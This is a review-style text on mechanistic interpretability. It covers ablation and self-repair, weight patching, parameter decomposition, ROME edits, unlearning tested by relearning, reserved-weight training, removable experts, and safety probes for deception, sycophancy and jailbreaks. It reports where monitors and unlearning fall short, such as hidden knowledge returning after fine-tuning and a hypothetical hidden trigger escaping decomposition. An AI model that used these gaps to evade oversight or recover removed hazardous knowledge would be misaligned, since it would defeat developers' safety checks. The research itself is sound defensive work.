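Recovery in an animal takes hours or weeks, but self-repair in a model happens within a single run and requires no learning. It happens because later parts of the model compute their output from whatever is in the residual stream. For example, some neurons normally erase part of what earlier heads have written. If a head's contribution is missing, these neurons erase less, which partly makes up for the loss.

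Even the rescaling step that models apply to the residual stream before choosing a word can cause some repair. Suppose the stream has length 10 and extends 5 units along the direction of the correct answer. After rescaling to length 1, the answer's share is 0.50. Deleting a head that supplied 2 of those 5 units and nothing else shortens the stream to about 9.2 units, so the share falls to 3 ÷ 9.2, or about 0.33. If the length had stayed at 10, the share would have fallen to 0.30. The drop is therefore 14% smaller than expected, even though no other part of the model has taken over the head's job.

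Newer results on larger models are consistent with this picture but don't measure it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues found that damaging any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Damaging several layers at once did, and deleting a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix caused repetition loops in 41% of answers. The lack of symptoms after single-layer damage could mean either that later layers compensated for the loss or that other layers were already doing the same work. Telling these apart would require checking whether the remaining parts change their output after the damage.

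For oversight, self-repair is one more reason to distrust null results from deleting parts one at a time.

### Copying weights instead of activations

Activation patching swaps activations between two realistic states, but Hanna and colleagues knew of no way to do the same with weights. A year later, Sun and colleagues proposed weight patching, which does this by copying weights from a second real model that has had extra training.

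A small example shows why copying activations isn't enough to find the source of a behaviour. Suppose extra training changes an early neuron so that it writes a signal, "answer in capitals", into the residual stream. A head in a middle layer, which training has not changed, passes this signal on to the last token. If a researcher copies the head's activation from the trained model into the original one, the signal appears, so the head looks like the source of the behaviour. If the researcher copies the head's weights instead, nothing happens, because they are the same in both models. Copying the early neuron's weights does produce the signal.

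To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues need a sign that the model has taken in an instruction. They run the trained model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference in the residual stream at one layer, which gives a direction v. F(M, x) is then the similarity between v and the activations of model M on input x at that layer. The restoration score of a component c is

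E_w(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's trained weights, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(trained, x) − F(base, x)]

The score is the share of the similarity gap between the original (base) model and the trained model that closes when the base model receives this one component's trained weights. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the trained model and 0.35 after the swap, the score is (0.35 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.25.

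They applied this to pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and to six kinds of instruction, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas. They studied the capitals instruction most closely. There, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two sets of components.

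Further tests supported the idea that each list contains components with a different job. Deleting a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but putting their trained weights into the base model restored little of it. The early neurons were also necessary, but as a group they could restore much of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which early neurons are the source of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and later neurons act on it by changing which words the model chooses.

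The general pattern was similar for all six instructions, but the components differed. Restoring the 2,000 early neurons found for one instruction usually helped that instruction most. No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set could make it collapse. Scoring or removing components one at a time will therefore understate how much such neurons matter.

The method may favour neurons over attention heads as sources. For each head, Sun and colleagues copy the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, because several heads may share them. The score therefore misses anything that training stored in the key and value weights.

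Computing time is another limit. Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient-based approximation took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test.

The method also needs two versions of a model and a usable direction v. Sun and colleagues used only six instructions because the directions for the others in their test set were too weak. A developer who suspects that recent fine-tuning introduced a bad behaviour has both versions and could look for the responsible weights. If the model learned the behaviour in its original training, there may be no comparable version without it.

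### Splitting the weights into pieces

Heads, neurons and layers are convenient units because engineers designed them, but training is free to ignore these boundaries. A made-up attention layer with two heads shows how. Each head computes a single number from two features of the input, A and B, using these weights:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 1 | −1 |

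When A is present, both heads output 1. When B is present, head 1 outputs 1 and head 2 outputs −1. The left column is a complete mechanism for A, and the right column is one for B. Deleting the left column eliminates the response to A in both heads and leaves the response to B unchanged. But deleting either head removes half of each response, so an experimenter who deleted heads would conclude that both functions are spread over the whole layer.

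Parameter decomposition, the method with which Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights, looks for pieces like these columns. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term u·vᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It multiplies the vector u by how far the incoming vector extends along the direction v. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the terms don't capture. In the example, v picks out feature A or B, and u lists what each head receives. In a real model, features are directions rather than single coordinates, so removing one term usually changes every weight in the matrix a little.

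A matrix has many decompositions, and splitting the table into rows would also give two rank-one pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add two requirements, faithfulness and minimality. Faithfulness requires the pieces to add up to the model's actual weights, which keeps Δ small. Minimality requires that as few pieces as possible matter on any one input. This favours the columns in the example, because an input with only feature A needs one column but both rows. They also penalise pieces that matter too often, which encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs.

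The most demanding requirement concerns the pieces that seem not to matter. A small network estimates the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. The method may then scale each piece by any factor between its g and 1, and the model's output should barely change. Removing a piece with g = 0, fully or partly, should therefore make little difference, however the other pieces are scaled within their own ranges.

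Combinations matter because parts can cancel each other out. For example, one part might add 3 to a score on some input while another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all apparently idle parts at once would count both as idle. The stricter test also deletes each part alone, which changes the score by 3, so it counts both as important.

Nobody can check every combination of pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on toy networks, and that version checked random combinations. The 2026 version also searches for the combination that does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues think this search was important for finding the pieces that really matter, and that its effect casts doubt on most of the subnetworks other methods have identified.

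For their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, they allowed the method up to 38,912 pieces across 24 main weight matrices. It used 9,972 of them, and on average only 205 mattered at any one token. When they varied the limit from half to four times that size, the number of pieces in use hardly changed. That is a good sign, because some methods that study activations keep splitting features into narrower ones as the limit rises.

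The result is still only a rough copy of the original model. With only the important pieces switched on, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Longer searches for harmful combinations of pieces also find ones that do far more damage. The shift in the model's predictions, where 0 means no change from the original, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but a model that changes this much is using some of the pieces the method had marked as idle.

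### One mechanism in several heads

Most of the attention pieces examined had weight in more than one head. One example is attention to the previous token, a common behaviour that researchers usually attribute to a "previous-token head". The model's second layer has such a head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but other heads in that layer do the same less strongly.

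Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention to recent tokens to two pieces of the model's weights, one that affects what the attention heads look for and one that affects what they find. Deleting the first piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while deleting any other piece of the same kind made no visible difference. They found weak evidence that the heads then carry forward different information about the earlier token, which would help explain why a model uses several heads for this.

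The piece that picks out recent tokens is also paired with one that responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries, over short distances in some heads and long distances in others. Other mechanisms are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a pair that connects verbs such as "is" with an earlier "it" is mostly in one head, with a smaller part in another. This pair is rather crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

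A mechanism can therefore be compact without being confined to one part of the model. In this model, a piece of an attention matrix consists of two vectors of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 numbers in all, while the full matrix has 589,824. Yet that piece spans all six heads. An experimenter who deleted heads one by one would see gradual losses whichever heads were deleted, much as Lashley did when he damaged different parts of rats' brains, and would miss the single change that removes the behaviour.

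The same can hold across layers, but a mechanism then needs several pieces because each piece belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey recovered such mechanisms in toy networks, where they knew in advance which pieces belonged together. In a language model, researchers have to work out the grouping.

Whether a mechanism counts as localized therefore depends on how the weights are divided into parts. The imagined hundred components could not be narrowed down to a few heads or neurons. But if all of them had been neurons in one layer that read the same direction, a single rank-one piece of the weights would have described them, and removing it would have disabled all hundred. This supports searching for mechanisms, because failing to find a compact one among heads doesn't show that none exists. It also makes the claim that one exists harder to refute, because there is always another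 way to divide the weights.

The two previous-token pieces are imperfect evidence because each may contain more than one mechanism. Minimality can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs use one without the other, and both pieces matter at nearly every token. In the discussion under Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, one participant accepted that the method would struggle with several circuits in the same layer that are all active all the time.

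### From 67 million parameters to billions

The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, some 15,000 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. An earlier paper, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), studied a somewhat larger model, GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Its scope was much narrower, because it decomposed the model using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Christensen and Smith found pieces in the first layer that the model needed to name the right sport for one athlete but not the other. Without its piece for Woods, the model could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf, so the piece held only the link from Woods to golf. It is hard to know from two sentences what else the pieces do.

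In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues thought their newer method was more or less ready for large models. In September, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. They gave a language model, acting as judge, four passages that activated one piece and a fifth taken from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the judge was right 37% of the time in GPT-2 small, but only 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B. In the two larger models, the judge found almost nothing in common between the passages that activated a piece.

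Cao and colleagues' own method scored 57% on Qwen-3-8B. It ties each piece to a feature of the activations, so the piece switches on only when that feature is present. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, instead of relying on the model's final output many layers later. Cao and colleagues had to choose the settings for both methods, so the comparison may favor their own, but the older method's chance-level score still suggests that it may scale poorly.

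They also decomposed all 72 main matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. The circuit lets the model complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found pieces that matched several of the known steps, and removing one pair of pieces largely suppressed the attention pattern that one step depends on. The training used no labels from the known circuit, so these results are fair evidence that the pieces correspond to something the model does. Some similar pieces remained unexplained, and others were broader than expected, responding to the word after any name instead of only the word after "John".

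Cao and colleagues' method scored better, but it doesn't require that the pieces add up to the weights or that idle pieces be removable in any combination. They left out these requirements because adding them to a related method generally made its results worse. Their pieces are easier to interpret and work in larger models, but give less assurance that they include everything important. This may be a good trade-off for an engineer who wants to find and change a known behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues have already used their own pieces to edit a model by hand.

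It is a worse trade-off for anyone who wants to show that a behaviour is absent, and even the stricter method could miss a behaviour that is present. That method accounts for every weight, but it identifies which pieces matter from the text it processes. The imagined switch that responds to one string of twelve characters would have no effect on ordinary text, so its weight could end up in a piece marked as unused, or in the remainder Δ, which the method treats as unimportant by definition.

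## Editing and removing what a model has learned

If the repair argument is right, edits to the right weights should be more selective and harder to undo than edits of the same size elsewhere. Most tests have used simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, because a fact has one right answer that an editor can swap for another. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that tests on simple facts leave open whether the findings hold for other things that models learn.

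### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to find where a model recalls a fact and a way to rewrite that fact. The search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and the experimenter saves all its activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which obscures the subject of the prompt and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores one activation, at one layer and one token, to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact. Repeating the third run for every layer and token produces a map of which activations carry that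 information.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's contribution recovered 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

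Tracing finds a location in the activations. To test whether the weights there store the fact, they built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix W in one middle-layer MLP. ROME treats W as a memory. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector Wk with information about the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor takes three steps:

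1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after a number of short random texts, and average the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. This gives k.
2. Search for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change W so that it returns v when it receives k, and disturb its other outputs as little as possible.

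The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the correction that the subject needs. The rest determines how much of that correction any other input receives. C, which the editor estimates from Wikipedia text, steers the change away from directions that ordinary inputs use a lot. If we assume for simplicity that all directions are equally common and that k has length 1, another input q receives the fraction k·q of the correction. An input at right angles to k receives none, but if the vector for another tower has k·q = 0.3, it receives 30% of the correction towards Paris.

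On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so that score alone is little evidence that ROME works better. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits also worked on reworded prompts and left answers about other subjects unchanged, while the competing methods did only one of these.

Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If they are right, a successful edit in one layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

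### Edits that work in the wrong layer

ROME's default layer comes from tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts one by one in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They found many of the facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change, some in the first three layers and others around layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

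Tracing results did little to predict where edits would succeed, although edits should have worked best where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

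ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the rest could have been explained by tracing, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest in a task they had designed to resemble tracing, where the edited model must give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

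Their tentative explanation is that layers add information to the residual stream bit by bit, so a strong edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better on average. But it didn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact. The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

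### Many heads that do equally well

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited part of a model is where the learned information or behavior is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) constructs a case in which this evidence looked very strong but was misleading.

Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. The earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Pushing the output of those heads in the "true" direction made the model more truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch added a control in which they applied the same kind of push to 16 random heads. This was much less effective and often had no noticeable effect.

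But this control was unfair, because the experimenters had used the same activations to choose the heads and to set the direction of the push. A head with a poor probe therefore also got a badly aimed push. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best edit for whichever heads they were testing. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful as unrestricted fine-tuning did, but 16 random heads often did too. They then tried 24 random heads individually. Five matched unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 heads in this model could each match it on their own.

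The single-head edits are only partly local. Each one writes through a single head, but the strength of what it writes depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, so it can use information from the others. This helps explain why edits to random heads succeed, but it doesn't restore the case for the original 16 heads, because edits to those had the same advantage.

A successful edit therefore shows that someone can control the behaviour from that site. To show that the site is special, an experimenter has to test the best edits at other sites too and find that they work less well. Engineers who only want to change the behaviour may welcome so many options, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, because a change elsewhere can alter the behaviour.

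Deleting attention heads tests whether the model needs them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing particular heads removes particular capabilities. This is better evidence of dependence than successful steering, though redundancy and the heads' other functions can still complicate the interpretation.

### A hand edit to one piece of the weights

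Bushnaq and colleagues tried an edit that relied on knowing what a specific piece of the weights does. They wanted their small decomposed model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, so that it would predict the letter "o" after the colon where the text would have been ":)". A rule that applied to every colon wouldn't work, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

They had found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the opening characters of emoticons and hardly to anything else, even the same characters in other contexts. In one piece, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the probability of "o". The edit worked as intended. They left the other five pieces unchanged, so the new output presumably outweighed what those pieces wrote.

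For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small added weight changes, to do the same job. The adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the model's predictions around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but its other predictions more. The adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit in both places. So for limiting side effects on text far from any emoticon, knowing the location helped more than having 10 training examples but less than having 947.

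Bushnaq and colleagues used the emoticon piece to select the adapters' training examples, so the comparison isn't quite between having a location and having none. They also call the case cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few pieces that dealt only with emoticons. But their editing technique was the first they tried, and they can say exactly what they changed. An engineer with few labelled examples might reasonably prefer such an edit.

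### Hiding a fact and deleting it

Getting a model to say "Paris" is weak evidence that "Seattle" has been removed, because the weights may still contain what the model needs to produce the old answer. A practical test is to train the model further on related text. If a little training brings the ability back, the edit had only hidden it. If the model needs about as much training as one that never had the ability, the edit has deleted it for most practical purposes.

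Judged this way, a good location can help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and confined each edit to a chosen set of components. They chose some sets by causal tracing and related methods, which measure effects on the final answer. Another set consisted of the MLP layers that look up the fact. For facts about athletes, they found these layers by training a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport and choosing the layers where its accuracy rose sharply. Both kinds of set had the same number of weights.

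Guo and colleagues edited a model to change the sports it associated with 16 or 64 athletes. The old answers were least likely to return after edits to the lookup layers, both when they asked multiple-choice questions and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Edits placed by the tracing methods were often no better than edits to the whole model. The researchers suggest that those methods favour later components, which turn a looked-up fact into an answer. Changing only these components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where the model can still use it by another route.

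This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. Both groups found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where to edit. But Hase and colleagues measured whether the edited model gave the desired answer, while Guo and colleagues also measured how easily the old answer came back, and the choice of location affected that second measure.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether an edit changed the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this by controlling where models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters stored facts. They wrote personal details for 1,200 imaginary people, divided the people into six groups, and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights set aside for this purpose. During training, text about a group could update only that group's weights. They then tested whether existing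 unlearning methods could remove the details of three groups and keep the rest.

Boglioni and colleagues measured precision with an AUROC for weights, which is the chance that a weight holding the target facts shows more sign of the edit than a weight that doesn't hold them. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three methods did much better than guessing, which scores 0.5. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. When the researchers gave a simple method the locations of the target weights, it scored 0.915, was slightly better at making the model forget the addresses, and let the fewest return after further training.

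This is the most direct evidence that knowing the right weights makes removal more lasting, but knowing them doesn't always help. For numerical details such as phone numbers, removal with SimNPO resisted relearning just as well when the method wasn't given the location. The planted locations are also artificial, because normal training wouldn't scatter a fact across randomly selected individual weights. The near-chance scores therefore don't show that the same methods would miss facts in an ordinary model.

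### Reserving weights during training

In LACUNA the experimenters created the location instead of finding it, and a developer could do the same. One reason to try is that an ordinary model may have no separate location to find. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorised them. They then looked for the neurons responsible and removed them. This worked fairly well when the repeated text was random tokens, but with ordinary stories it did more damage to the model's general ability. This suggests that memory for natural text uses the same mechanisms as general language skill.

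When Ghosal and colleagues trained a model so that repeated stories updated only certain neurons and all other text updated only the rest, the model became worse at predicting new stories. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. They got better results by giving each repeated text a few neurons that were active only for that text, while letting every text update the shared neurons. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the text-specific neurons removed more than half of the advantage that repeated texts had over unseen ones, without reducing general performance.

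Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, aim at whole subjects instead of single texts. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the subject that the developer may later want to remove. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | How the model runs | Weights the text may update |
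|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Normally | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | With the reserved weights at zero | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Normally | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on the text labelled as something else has already adapted the rest of the model to work without them, which should reduce the kind of dependence that Ghosal and colleagues encountered.

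In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its Spanish afterwards. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, including 144 million tokens in one run. After they removed the reserved weights, the model from that run was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the remaining weights. Once labelled Spanish has made the reserved weights specialise, unlabelled Spanish mostly updates them too. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the method removed more Spanish than filtering the labelled text out of training did, when the models were compared at the same level of English. However, the model learned English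 more slowly, and finished training about as good at it as the filtered model was 80% of the way through.

The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. Here the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. At the same level of general knowledge, the model contained less knowledge of biology than one trained without the biology articles, and less than one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Articles on those neighbouring subjects contain some biology, but the filters could only keep or discard whole articles.

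They then trained the models further on a mixture that included biology. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with a model that had nothing removed, and the two models trained on filtered text needed 85 million and 92 million. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a finished model so that its activations on the target subject drift towards a random direction. A model treated this way needed only 13 million tokens. By this test, RMU had mostly hidden the biology, while the masked model was about as far from knowing it as models that had never read the biology articles.

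These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help anyone do something dangerous. The researchers also expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. The method adds a small extra MLP to each layer for every restricted subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each one on or off separately, so one training run provides 16 versions of the model. Across model sizes, the versions with subjects switched off closely matched models trained on filtered text.

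When half of the training text had no labels, the new method removed considerably more ability than filtering did. On the removed subjects, the model still did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The new method therefore still left a good deal of ability in place. Roland and colleagues warn that some harmful abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them. They also don't know how later instruction training would affect the separation.

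Wang and Veitch's objection is weaker here. They showed that controlling a behaviour from one site doesn't rule out other sites. In these experiments, the developers delete the site and compare the remaining model with one that never saw the labelled text, which is a reasonable check for copies elsewhere. But someone has to name the subject before training starts, so developers could not have reserved weights for the twelve-character switch, which nobody knew would be there.

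### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Developers can't reserve weights in a model they have already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to create the location after training. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token.

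They add eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weaken the originals. They then continue training, allowing hazardous text to update only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while both can update the routers. Additional training objectives encourage the routers to send hazardous text, but not general text, to the new experts. Finally, they remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

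On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing scores 25%, the original Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 83.2%. The finished model scored 80.8% with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of questions on biology and health. In another model, cutting out the new experts lowered the hazardous biology score to 64.3%, while cutting out the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it almost unchanged at 78.9%.

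But the experts held only part of the knowledge. Removing them from Qwen3.5 without the RMU step left a score of 62.9%. Of the 50.8-point total drop, about 20 points came from deleting experts and about 30 from RMU, the method that had mostly hidden biology knowledge in Shilov and colleagues' test.

Jin and colleagues report that their method holds up much better than RMU alone. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded life-science material, a Qwen3.5 model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while theirs rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But they got the 42.8% by reattaching the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and removing them again afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version can't, because it comes without those experts.

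When they fine-tuned the public version directly, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly what it had been after they removed the experts but before they applied RMU. A second model did the same, ending at 64.6% compared with 64.3% before RMU. In both models, fine-tuning seems to have brought back what RMU had hidden, but not what deleting the experts had removed. The third model, Gemma 4, also kept some of the benefit of RMU, ending at 55.7% compared with 70.2% before RMU.

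## Reading a model's state from its activations

To build a probe, developers need access to the model's activations and labelled examples of whatever they want to detect. They don't have to choose which weights to change. An engineer removing knowledge from a model does, and a poor choice leaves some of the knowledge behind.

### How developers build a safety probe

In the simplest case, the examples are prompts. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, fitted a linear probe to the average of each prompt's activations at one layer, using a public collection of about 87,000 training examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless".

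Behaviours such as deception need more care, because a probe may learn the label from the wording. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made two copies of each of 306 true facts, one beginning with an instruction to be an honest assistant and the other with an instruction to be a deceptive one. In both copies, the assistant's reply was the opening words of the fact. They recorded activations only on the reply, because a probe trained on activations from the instruction could have learned to recognise the word "deceptive".

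To choose a layer, they fitted a simple probe at each of the model's 32 layers, tested each probe on held-out examples, and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This was layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief), and layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations.

The best way for a probe to combine activations across tokens depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Probes that read only the last token did worst at detecting high-stakes conversations, where any part of the conversation can reveal the stakes. They did best at distinguishing sycophantic replies from candid ones, because those replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word.

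The developer then sets a threshold by deciding how much each kind of error matters. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed cyberattack request at 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question at 2. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples.

A monitor that runs while the model writes has the further difficulty of scoring incomplete replies. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by giving more weight in training to the tokens that the probe currently scores as most harmful. The opening then has little effect on training,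 and the probe can rate it harmless. They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. When the probe is in use, they replace this with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

None of these steps shows which weights produce the signal. The signal is easy to read at the chosen layer, but the attention heads and neurons that wrote it could be in any earlier layer.

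### Larger models are easier to read

Each new model needs a new probe, and developers have usually had to build the probe to find out how well it works. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether they could predict how well a probe would work from the size of the model and the number of labeled examples. In many public datasets, the words alone reveal the label, so Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which two examples share all their text except the part that decides the label.

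In the truth dataset, for example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version has the Marine Corps instead. In the dataset of harmful requests, someone asks which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and in the harmless version they ask about stage money. The other four datasets cover sycophancy, violations of content policies, jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) and harmful requests hidden in data that an AI agent reads. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels.

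They measured a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For truth judgement in the Qwen2.5 family, with a million labels and a probe that reads every layer, the errors closely followed

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 7^(−0.22) is about 0.65, so the predicted error is about 0.098. Such a probe scores a random false statement above a random true one about 90% of the time. Doubling the size of the model reduces the error by 14%, and halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

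Larger models also need fewer labels. With few labels every probe is close to guessing, and as labels are added its error falls towards the floor E(N). The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to cover half that distance. The largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. Wu and Wei combined both effects in one formula, where D is the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D·√N)

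With 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the last fraction is about 0.11 and the error is about 0.14. Using 1 million labels would only lower the error to about 0.10. The formula smooths over differences between models. It puts the halfway point at about 4,800 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest, while Wu and Wei found 8,200 and 240 when they fitted each model separately.

The size law had the same form in the other families and tasks, with different constants. On truth judgement, doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the family. Wu and Wei also fitted the law to a family's smaller models and used it to forecast how well a probe would do on the next size up. In 72% of these forecasts, the predicted error was off by no more than 0.02.

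This suggests that these properties become easier to read as models grow, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on readouts. But part of the improvement on the truth dataset probably comes from larger models having learned more facts. A probe can't recover where Bruce Darnell served from a model's activations unless the model has learned it.

The results also provide little evidence about whether a model's next action can be read from its activations. In the jailbreak dataset, for example, every example ends with the same refusal, and the label records whether the request was harmful. Most of the evidence comes from base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns them into assistants. When Wu and Wei tested the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, the errors were lower at every size, but they tested only truth judgement and used a simpler probe.

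### Where the Gemini probes failed

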